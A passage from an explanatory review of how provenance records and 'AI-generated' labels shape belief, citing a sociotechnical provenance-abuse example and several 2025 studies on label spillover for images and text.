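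Attackers can exploit these reactions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes sociotechnical attacks, which take advantage of people's trust in provenance. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a small patch of sky in a genuine photograph of a protest, then post the result. The new record would correctly show AI editing, and viewers might conclude that the protest never happened.

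Experiments with AI labels show how readily people draw that kind of conclusion. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States to judge 24 social media posts. The control group saw no labels. The others saw "AI-Generated" on AI images, although for some of them the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts. Compared with the control group, participants with labels responded as follows:

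| Claim | AI-generated image | Human-made image |
|---|---|---|
| True | Believed it less | No clear difference |
| False | Believed it less | Believed it more |

Participants treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true. This helped with false claims that had AI images, which people judged correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But it hurt elsewhere, and labels made people slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. On a scale where 0 means guessing, their average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them.

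Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar spillover among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Labels reduced belief in the labelled AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.057. Most of the increase seemed to come from genuine photographs, for which greater belief is justified, though the study was too small to be sure. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost identical effects, which suggests that people reacted more to seeing a warning than to its meaning.

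For text, the effect of an AI label depends on what is measured. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that UK adults considered an article less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, but that the label had limited wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some of them that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups, so even a reader who knows that a model wrote the deposits article may still believe the seven-day rule.
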